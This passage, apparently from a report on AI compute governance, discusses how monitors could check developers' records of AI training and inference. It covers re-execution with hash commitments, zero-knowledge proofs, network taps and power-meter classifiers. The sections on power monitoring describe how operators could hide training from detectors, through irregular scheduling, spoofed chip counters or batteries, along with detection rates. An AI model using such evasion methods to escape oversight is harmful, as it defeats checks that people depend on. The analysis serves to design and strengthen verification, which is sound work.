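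The companies also want to keep the assessors of different developers apart, which is a further obstacle to pooling. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says that METR's embedded team at Anthropic already works in isolation, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees.

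METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that, even within METR, only the researchers directly involved may know about a developer's unreleased models, which they discuss under code names. These precautions make developers more willing to share information. But if nobody at METR may see two companies' records together, METR cannot pool its audits of different companies. A compute monitor would need at least a small team with permission to compare job logs, bills and inventories from every member.

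### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an outside assessor learns comes from employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

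In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three fired researchers warned that the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from working with outsiders.

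OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI remained committed to outside assessors. The company generally keeps employment matters private and did not publish the investigation's findings.

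The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to dismiss staff who mishandled confidential material, and it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors the following month. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dispute could make other employees more cautious, because they don't know what the three dismissed employees are supposed to have shared. An employee who is unsure whether a job log is too sensitive to give to an auditor has a strong reason to say nothing. Clear written rules on what staff may hand over would protect employees and the company's secrets.

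### The developers' reasons

Developers' main argument for secrecy is that the records would help their competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the October redactions partly on commercial grounds. He also argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. In the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

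This is a good argument for not publishing details of a new training method. It is harder to assess when a redaction protects both public safety and the company's commercial position, as McCandlish says these did. Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed, but an assessor who has seen the material can judge whether the safety reason is credible. METR did this in 2025, when it read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

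The argument is weaker for compute totals. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about compute commercially sensitive. A competitor could learn something from a detailed breakdown of the company's projects, but it would learn little about training a better model from knowing that 4 percent of a developer's chip time was unexplained. A monitor could examine the full logs and publish only that figure, or only whether the developer had stayed within a limit.

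Developers have reason to withhold records even from a monitor, because it might leak their secrets. The risk is serious in a pool, where one careless or dishonest employee could expose several developers at once. But developers already trust cloud operators with much of the relevant information, such as how many chips they rent and for how long. They have the strongest case for withholding code, model architecture and customers' data. A monitor could count chip-hours without most of these, and could inspect a sample on the developer's premises when it needs to check what a workload was for.

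### Turning missing records into evidence

A monitor can draw conclusions from a missing record only if it knows the record should exist. The simplest way to ensure this is to agree on a fixed list of required records before the audit begins. For example, every developer in the pool might have to provide its chip inventory, job log and cloud bills for the same 90 days. After its pilot, METR similarly recommended clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. The monitor should also publish the list of participants at the start, so nobody can leave unnoticed.

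Numbered entries do the same for the contents of a log. Suppose the job scheduler numbers jobs in sequence, and the numbers for the quarter run from 1 to 5,000. If the monitor receives 4,960 entries, it knows 40 are missing and can ask for them. Without the numbers, the shorter log would look complete. The count does not show how large the missing jobs were. If they averaged 100,000 H100-hours each, they could contain about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, more than half the European threshold. Numbering also cannot reveal a job that was never logged, which the monitor would have to find by compute accounting.

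A published assessment can use a similar index. METR's October report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The table lets readers see some of what is missing, but METR found it could not describe certain redactions clearly without revealing sensitive information.

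Publishing which developers refuse to disclose their records gives those with good results a reason to cooperate. Suppose the four developers in the earlier example all refused to disclose their unexplained shares, and readers knew only that the average was 6 percent. Developer A, at 2 percent, would look better if it published. Readers would then expect an average of 7.3 percent from the other three, so B would gain by publishing its 3 percent, and then C would gain by publishing its 4 percent. Only D would be left, and readers could calculate its share from the average and the other three figures. Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that readers know who is refusing, which a silent exit prevents, and that they can trust the published figures.

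Unravelling is less complete when honest developers have other reasons to refuse. Suppose that 10 of 100 developers have broken a rule, and that 80 percent of the rule-breakers and 20 percent of the others refuse to share a record. Eight rule-breakers and 18 honest developers would refuse, so a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 10 to 31 percent. If better protection for trade secrets reduced honest refusals to 5 percent, a refusal would raise it to 64 percent. Narrow grounds for refusal and secure ways to share records therefore make the remaining refusals much stronger evidence of a violation.

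The most demanding remedy is to assume that unaccounted-for compute went to the worst use that the monitor's other evidence allows. Dean and Larsen, for example, propose a rule that no more than 15 percent of compute may go to capabilities research. Suppose a developer shows that it used 12 percent for capabilities research and 83 percent for other purposes, but withholds the records for the last 5 percent. The monitor counts all 5 percent as capabilities research, which brings the total to 17 percent, over the limit. To comply, the developer would have to show that at least 2 of the 5 percentage points went to something else. It could keep the other 3 secret, but they would count against its allowance for capabilities research.

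If the rules limit training runs, they also need to set in advance what utilisation the monitor assumes for chips without records, or the developer and the monitor will argue over it each time. If one of these developers withheld records for 3 percent of its compute, those chips could support a training run just below the Californian threshold at 40 percent utilisation, but above it at 60 percent.

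For the four-company pool, the worst case is that all of D's compute was unexplained, which would make the average 27 percent instead of the misleading 3. Because this is only an upper limit (the true figure was 6 percent), the monitor should publish it with the lower limit of about 2 percent, which assumes that all of D's compute was explained. The range is too wide to reveal much about D's chips, but it shows how much information the pool lost when D left. D can narrow the range at any time by returning with its records.

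Some gaps will be innocent, because equipment fails and some records never existed. If the monitor excused a fixed share of missing records, developers could use the allowance to hide the ones they least wanted seen. It would be better for the monitor to accept a substitute, such as the operator's bill for the same chips, and assume the worst case about what is missing only if the developer can't provide one.

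A monitor can publish worst-case figures without anyone's permission, but in a voluntary scheme the developer may ignore them. In 2025, METR suggested that the US government prepare to require reports of training runs above some size if circumstances warranted it. Such a legal duty would prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny by leaving the pool. It would also increase the temptation to falsify records, since a developer penalized for every gap may prefer to fill it with a false entry. Strict rules for missing records are therefore useful only if the monitor can also test the records it receives.

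## Checking records by repeating part of the computation

A monitor can test a record by running some of the computation again and comparing the result with what the developer recorded. Researchers call this re-execution. Training and inference are calculations, so repeating them with the same model, data and software should give the same numbers, provided the chips do the arithmetic in the same order. If a developer's log lists a training run as customer inference, repeating the supposed inference should not produce the recorded results. Repeating everything would double the amount of compute used, so the monitor repeats only a small random sample.

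### Commit, choose, repeat, compare

The developer first commits to its records by putting them through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string called a hash, and sending the hash to the monitor. The monitor learns almost nothing about the records from the hash. But nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash, so the monitor can tell later whether the developer has changed even a single digit.

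A developer can commit to millions of segments with one hash by using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each segment, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To open one segment out of a million, the developer reveals that segment and about 20 hashes, which are enough for a verifier to recalculate the final hash.

Once the monitor has the hash, it picks segments at random. For each one, the developer supplies the training data, the settings and the model's parameters at the start of the segment. A machine the monitor trusts then repeats the calculation and compares the result with the committed one. The monitor has to choose the segments after the developer commits, because a developer who knew the sample in advance could falsify the others.

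The mathematics is the same as for sampling chips. If a share f of the segments is false and the monitor checks s of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 percent of segments are false, 299 random checks will find at least one with 95 percent probability. This doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so 299 checks would also be enough for a fleet ten times as large.

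| Segments checked | 1 percent false | 0.3 percent false | 0.1 percent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 26 percent | 10 percent |
| 299 | 95 percent | 59 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 percent | 95 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent | 95 percent |

The middle column matters because a run at the European threshold would use about 0.3 percent of the million-chip fleet's compute over 90 days, too small a share for compute accounting to detect. But if the developer hid the run behind false records, about 1,000 checks would probably expose it.

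This assumes that the monitor samples by compute. Suppose the log has 10,000 jobs and the false one is by far the largest. A monitor who picked 299 jobs at random would have a 3 percent chance of choosing it. If the monitor instead picked 299 GPU-hours at random and checked the jobs they belonged to, a job with 1 percent of the hours would have a 95 percent chance of being checked.

The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always detects it. If checks caught only half of the false segments they tested, the chance of detection with 299 samples would fall from 95 to 78 percent, and the monitor would need 598 samples to return to 95 percent. Checks can also produce false alarms. If one in 1,000 honestly reported segments failed to reproduce because of a hardware fault, 299 checks would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

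Re-execution can take much less compute than the original run. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million GPU-hours. If Meta had divided the run into 100,000 equal segments, each would have been about a minute of the whole cluster's work. Repeating 299 of them would take 0.3 percent of the original compute, and a single rack of 72 similar chips would need nearly eight weeks to do it.

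Smaller segments would reduce the computation needed for each check, but the monitor needs the model's parameters as they were at the start of each segment. A copy of this model's parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would fill 81,000 terabytes. The developer could save fewer copies and recalculate the ones in between, but each check would then require more computation.

### Shavit's design

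This way of enforcing rules on AI training goes back to Shavit's 2023 proposal. It combined the international chip directory and the model fingerprints, which are snapshots of the parameters in a chip's memory, with a transcript of every training run. The developer would keep the transcript, which would include the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

An inspector who found a snapshot on a chip would ask the developer for the matching transcript. The two sides would check whether the training described in the transcript would have produced that snapshot. A snapshot with no valid transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run. Shavit assumed that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply, so a high chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

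Shavit acknowledged that the design would miss small training runs. It would also miss many of the chips already in use, because they lacked the necessary security features and governments might be unable to find them. He hoped older chips would gradually matter less.

Later designs collect evidence from the cables that connect the chips, to try to avoid depending on the chips themselves. An operator could add the necessary equipment to an existing data centre. These designs also cover inference, which Shavit mostly left out. Covering it has become more important as reinforcement learning has made inference a large part of training.

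### Network taps and isolated checking

The most detailed of these newer plans is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It describes a system for rival governments that trust neither each other nor each other's chips.

A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. In Cankaya's system, taps at the edge of each group of AI servers would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the monitor. The developer would keep the traffic, along with a list of which workload each part belongs to. Because the taps would hash everything, the developer couldn't choose which traffic to commit to.

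At any later time, the monitor could challenge a random set of hashes. The developer would feed the matching traffic into an isolated checking facility inside its data centre. The facility would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Each would check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the workload, and test whether it followed the rules. If all three agreed, the facility would release a minimal result, such as confirmation that the challenged hashes had passed.

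The systems could run the heavy calculations on ordinary AI chips, even if nobody fully trusted those chips. A small, simple device would give the chips the inputs but not the developer's claimed result. Compromised chips would then have to do the calculation to get the right answer, because they would have no result to copy.

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data match but the repeated calculation gives a different result, the record may be false, or there may be a technical fault. If the three systems disagree with one another, no result leaves the facility and an investigation begins. Both sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate, because a developer might blame a real violation on a malfunction, and a suspicious monitor might treat every malfunction as a violation.

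The plan suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a large model while exchanging only text with the outside, which a tap can easily record. During training, chips across the whole cluster exchange far more data. The monitor would have to either treat the entire cluster as one group or tap much faster connections. Cankaya lists the feasibility of such taps as an open question.

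Cankaya expects that the system would have to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, for companies and governments to accept it. Most of the components exist, but nobody has built the complete system and tested it by attacking it. One important part, a tamper-resistant filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, does not yet exist in the form he wants. He published the draft partly to find out what was wrong with it.

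### Getting the same numbers twice

Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives a slightly different answer. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each addition gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

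An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and in fast training software the order of addition can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. *DASH* (2026) reports that gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters, differed by around 10^-4 between identical training passes but matched exactly when the software fixed the order.

In inference, outputs vary between repeated runs mainly because chips process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software groups its additions. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this cause in September 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of a small model.

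A monitor could accept results that are close to the recorded ones but not identical, but any tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room for unrecorded changes. A tolerance could also lead to disputes when the machines in a checking facility produce slightly different results.

The overhead of exact reproducibility has fallen quickly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that Thinking Machines' method had an overhead of about 61.5 percent, and the developers of the SGLang inference software soon cut this to about 34 percent. Even so, *LLM-42* (2026) found in one test that a single request for reproducible output reduced the speed of its whole batch by 56 percent. The paper proposes enforcing reproducibility only for the requests that need it.

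*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's main models, describes software that makes both training and inference reproducible with "minimal performance overhead". The report gives no overall figure for this overhead, but it is useful evidence because DeepSeek had a commercial reason to keep its software fast. DeepSeek wanted reproducibility for its own purposes, such as finding the causes of training failures.

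Much of the extra time needed to make training reproducible comes from one operation, the backward pass through the model's attention layers. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the reproducible modes of two widely used programs take 24 and 19 percent longer than the ordinary modes. With the paper's new method, the time for a full training step on a billion-parameter model was within 0.5 percent of normal.

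*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) gives an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for training a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. Larger models are harder because developers often split each layer among several chips, which then have to exchange data. The existing settings that make this traffic reproducible slow it by 64 to 89 percent, so developers would need new software.

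Monitors may be able to repeat inference exactly while avoiding most of the loss of performance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that common inference software already gives repeatable results if the monitor knows enough about the original run. The developer has to record the chip type, the exact model, how it was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the only one of these that changes from moment to moment. Cankaya also reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips in software, so a monitor would not need identical hardware.

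This only works if the order of addition never depends on timing. In training software it often does, especially in the backward pass, so developers would still have to replace those parts. Even so, non-reproducible arithmetic now looks like an engineering problem that adds perhaps a few percent of overhead to many training runs, rather than a fundamental obstacle to re-execution.

### Proofs in place of a trusted machine

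A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a monitor that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing secrets such as the model's parameters. The monitor checks the proof on its own computer, so no equipment it controls has to handle the developer's data. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the original calculation.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the overhead was about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load. One H100 GPU could prove about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. An ordinary processor could check the proof of a 1,024-token request in about 17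 seconds.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that FlashProve can prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, while the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models.

FlashProve is still far from covering ordinary use. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. FlashProve hides the parameters but not the model's architecture. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas providers normally use decimals. Ticong says in *Anthropic Wants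 to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. An honest provider could therefore fail the strictest version of the test.

An overhead of 72 times may be practical if the monitor asks for proofs of only a sample of requests. Proving one request in 10,000 would add about 0.7 percent to the computation needed for inference. Cankaya calculates that even with an older, slower proof system, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 serving a model with 13 billion parameters could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the monitor could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips.

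*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent follow-up to Anthropic's prototype, samples within each reply. The provider runs its usual decimal arithmetic, then proves a random selection of the steps. At the default setting, however, the system is not designed to catch errors that affect up to just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. The method might be good enough to catch a provider who substituted a cheaper model, but a compute monitor would usually look for much smaller discrepancies.

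Proofs of training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a proof system on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and proving a 512-token challenge took 16 to 131 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest of these models and was trained on nearly 16 trillion tokens. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

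Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could reduce the added cost to between 2 and 10 percent of the training budget. Before training, the developer would commit to the model architecture, data and initial parameters. During training, it would commit to selected intermediate results at every step. Network taps would provide independent evidence that the chips had exchanged the expected data. An auditor would close the record before revealing which steps it had chosen. The developer would then repeat those steps and prove that the results matched both its commitments and the tapped traffic. This design would still depend on re-execution and reproducible arithmetic, but the developer would repeat the steps on its own machines.

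In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list 13 unsolved problems. The first version would leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, and these exclusions cover much of what leading developers do. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which model is running as achievable with current methods, but leaves verifying training to future research.

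### One checking facility for several developers

Pooled monitoring could make re-execution cheaper by letting several developers share a checking facility. Cankaya thinks a facility might need only three server racks. If four developers had ten sites each, putting a facility at every site would require 120 racks, plus guards and inspectors at 40 locations. Most of that equipment would probably be idle much of the time, because the monitor would repeat only a tiny fraction of the work.

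A shared facility would also apply the same test to every developer, so the monitor could compare their failure rates. If one developer's segments failed to reproduce ten times as often as the others', the monitor would have a reason to investigate. A monitor with only one developer's results might not know whether the failure rate was normal. But the facility would have to test its own equipment carefully, because a fault could affect every developer's results.

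The main objection to a shared facility is security. With a facility at each site, secret data never leave the developer's premises. A shared facility would require developers to send model parameters and customer data to a place that also receives their competitors' data. Cankaya leaves the choice open because each extra facility is another place where a leak could happen, but sending data between sites requires a transfer method that everyone considers secure. Leaks from a checking facility are especially serious because even a few bits could reveal something valuable. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove most of the security problem, since developers could produce them on their own premises and send nothing else.

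Sharing a facility does not reduce the number of checks needed for each developer. Suppose four developers each have the same number of segments, and 1 percent of one developer's segments are false. The false segments are only 0.25 percent of the pool, so 299 checks spread across the pool would have a 53 percent chance of finding one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one regardless of which developer it came from, the monitor would need to check 299 segments from each developer, or 1,196 in all.

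Commitments can also help a pooled monitor link the parts of a training run split between two operators. If one operator's record ends with a partly trained model and the other's begins with the same model, the hashes of the parameters will match, and the monitor could compare them without seeing the model. A mismatch doesn't rule out a split run, because changing even one parameter between the two records would change the hash.

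### Work that was never declared

Even perfect re-execution tests only the records the monitor has. Suppose a developer with a million chips commits to honest records for 95 percent of its compute and provides nothing for the rest. Every sample will pass, whether the monitor checks 299 segments or 299,000. The other 5 percent could contain a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which sampling would miss because the monitor has no record of it.

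Re-execution makes it easier to find such a gap. The hardest part of compute accounting is knowing how many chip-hours a declared workload should have taken. A monitor that repeats a segment on similar hardware can measure this directly and notice if the developer has exaggerated. Without that comparison, a developer could pass by doing a small amount of genuine work and claiming that it occupied many more chips. Song points out that even a valid proof shows that the provider has a correct record of the calculation, but not which chips performed it.

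Network taps also help detect undeclared workloads, because they record all traffic from the servers they monitor, whether or not the developer declares the work. Traffic that no declared workload can explain would be evidence of an undeclared one. But the taps have to cover every connection, and Cankaya's design needs further defences against signals that leave by other physical routes. Taps also provide no information about data centres where they aren't installed.

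A clean result from re-execution shows that the declared work is probably genuine, but it should not raise a monitor's estimate of its coverage, because it gives no information about chips without records. To learn whether those chips were busy, the monitor needs evidence that exists even when the developer records nothing, such as the chips' electricity use.

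## Checking records against power meters and chip counters

Power measurements can expose false records as well as unlogged work. A training run logged as customer inference will probably show a pattern of power use that doesn't fit inference, even if the hours match the operator's bill. Researchers use the term "workload classification" for inferring the type of job from such measurements.

A site's total electricity use reveals much less than the pattern of that use, because the energy needed for one operation varies so widely. Kimpson and colleagues found that it varied 25-fold on an Nvidia A100 chip, depending mainly on the number format. They calculate that even if the monitor has confirmed the format of the declared work, total energy cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work might use a faster format.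 In a test, they hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than honest work could have. Re-executing the declared work would lower the limit from 116 to 34 percent, but only if the monitor also knew the chips' clock speed, which no ready-to-use method can establish.

### Why training has a rhythm

The chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, and none can start the next until the exchange is complete. Thousands of chips therefore swing between high and low power together, so their fluctuations don't average out, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. The calculation phase typically fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), and a cycle takes roughly a second.

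Estimates of the swing's size differ. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre using a model that assumes an average drop of about 30 percent, so the signal at some real sites could be stronger than in their simulations.

Inference usually has no regular cycle. A server handles many customers' requests together, adding new ones and removing finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. New prompts also cause short bursts of power use at irregular times. But servers that only process prompts may repeat a regular cycle when under heavy load, and so may large batches of offline inference.

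Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because its inference stages may lack the usual rhythm of training. None of the three main training-detection studies discussed below reports a test on it.

### From the chip to the classifier

Power readings are most detailed at the chip. A fast sensor on the chip's power cable can pick out the phases of a single training step, including a brief dip when the chip updates the model's parameters. Further from the chip, power supplies smooth out the fastest changes, and the power used by other equipment makes the rest harder to detect. A meter where electricity enters the building can still record the slower changes that all the chips share.

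The meter has to be fast enough to capture the rhythm of a training run's power use. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, their detector found only 33 percent of training runs. A billing meter that reported every 15 minutes would show how much power a site used, but not the rhythm.

Software then checks whether the readings look like training. One common tool is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Researchers train it on labelled examples described by measurements such as how much the power varies and at which frequencies.

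Kimpson and colleagues used a different method, which needs no labelled examples of training. Their software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and searches for a frequency that stands out from one frame to the next. It allows the frequency to drift, because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow every step. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23 percent of runs with moderate drift.

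### Three studies of training detection

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which measure such things as power, temperature and memory use. They did this during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly identified about 3 percent of other work as training. These figures depend on the operator reporting the counters honestly. The runs included disguised training of kinds the classifier had been trained to recognise.

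Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads, which Rahman and Tajdari designed after studying an earlier version of the classifier. After they added examples of these disguises to the classifier's training data, it detected all of them. It also detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, even when its training data had not included that disguise. That result is more relevant to large training runs, although the tests used at most eight chips.

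For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took about 10 million readings a second during five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

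Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent in the cases they measured. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra test for the parameter update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. But they designed that test with this disguise in mind, so it may work less well against a new one.

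The facility-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues tests the setup closest to what a monitor could install without access to individual chips. In tests that used only simulated power readings, their detector found at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without training.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
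|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Counters inside the chip | Current probe on the chip's power cables | Power meter for the whole facility |
| Data | About 1,400 runs on nine chip models | 1,610 recordings from one chip | Simulated data-centre power |
| Main result | 98.2 percent accuracy | 97 percent accuracy | At least 96 percent detection at 1 percent false alarms |
| Hardest disguises | 43 to 87 percent | 48 to 88 percent, or at least 98 percent with the extra test | 27 percent of five-minute windows, but 87 percent of runs over a day |

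These percentages do not show which sensor is best. The first two studies reported accuracy, which depends on the mix of workloads tested, while the facility study measured how much training it detected at a fixed false-alarm rate. The first two also classified one chip or a small group of chips at a time, whereas a facility meter measures the combined power use of everything on the site.

### The cost of hiding from a facility meter

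Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of concealment that change how training is scheduled or mixed with other work. Only irregular scheduling hid a large share of training from their detector. In its strongest form, it hid 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a large training run lasts days or months. The detector caught 44 percent of runs concealed this way within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Most of the remaining 13 percent would probably have escaped detection however long monitoring continued.

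Irregular scheduling also makes training less efficient. In tests with a model of 30 million parameters, two versions of this scheduling needed 93 and 267 percent more compute to reach the same performance. The version that needed less extra compute was also harder to detect, and careful tuning reduced its overhead to 81 percent.

If a 93 percent penalty applied to a run that normally takes 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to hide about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be 0.6 percent of the million-chip fleet's compute over 90 days instead of 0.3 percent, so the run would be easier to find through compute accounting. But Llama 3.1 405B has more than 13,000 times as many parameters as the test model, and the penalty could be quite different at that scale.

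The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, because it depends on how inference behaves. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training power on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against real power readings. Their detector also looks for a regular rhythm, so it can be triggered by non-AI computing with a similar cycle, a regular stream of inference requests, or the chips' own power controls. The monitor could list the known rhythms at each site, but would need access to the hardware.

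Batteries between the chips and the meter could also flatten the signal completely if they had enough capacity, and an operator might install them for a legitimate reason, such as protecting the electricity grid. The monitor would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Counters and independent sensors

Chips already have counters, and reading them does not noticeably slow the chip. However, the operator controls the software that reads them and could report false values or replay old ones, a problem that a better classifier can't solve.

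Rahman and Tajdari list three protections the counters would need. The monitor's software must read the counters through a path the operator cannot alter, the readings must carry a cryptographic signature, and the chip must verify that nobody has replaced the software. Ansari points out that chip makers designed today's counters for debugging, not for use against a hostile operator.

The counters are more useful when the operator is honest and the monitor suspects a customer. A developer that rents chips can disguise its training but cannot easily change the readings, because it normally does not control the cloud provider's software. The provider's readings would then be another counterpart record and, like a bill, could be unreliable if the two firms collude.

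A current probe or power meter does not rely on the operator's chips or software, but it is still inside the operator's building. The monitor has to own the sensor, choose its specifications and make sure no power supply bypasses it. It also has to protect the sensor and its data connection against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require a continuous presence on site. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence.

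The monitor should also calibrate its own meters. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips where the racks' power supplies consistently overstate power use. Meta corrects these readings with sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks. Panels like these could be a practical place for a monitor's meters, since metering every chip would take 83,000 probes at this site alone.

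Fast probes can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered a model's architecture, and even its parameters, from physical signals. Developers would have more reason to object to chip-level probes than to a meter that reads the whole building's power a few times a second.

### Comparing power with the declared workload

A monitor can also check declared workloads against their physical signatures, as Baker and colleagues suggested. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 running a small model. He recorded the chip's current in three states: idle, processing prompts, and generating replies. His software then flagged any current that differed from these recordings.

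The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Non-AI computing also triggered alarms, so an alarm showed only that the work was undeclared, not necessarily that it was training. That is still useful to a monitor if the rules require developers to declare all their computing.

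The method depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. A monitor would notice that mistake, but might not notice recordings contaminated with training, because the software can then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on honest work. The monitor therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly check that the system still flags known training. It also needs recordings from several days, because software using a short reference from one session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

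### False alarms across a pool

A low error rate can still produce an unmanageable number of alarms. Suppose a pool has 200 sites, each with a facility meter, and the monitor tests every five-minute window. There are 288 windows in a day, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would give

200 × 288 × 0.01 = 576 false alarms a day

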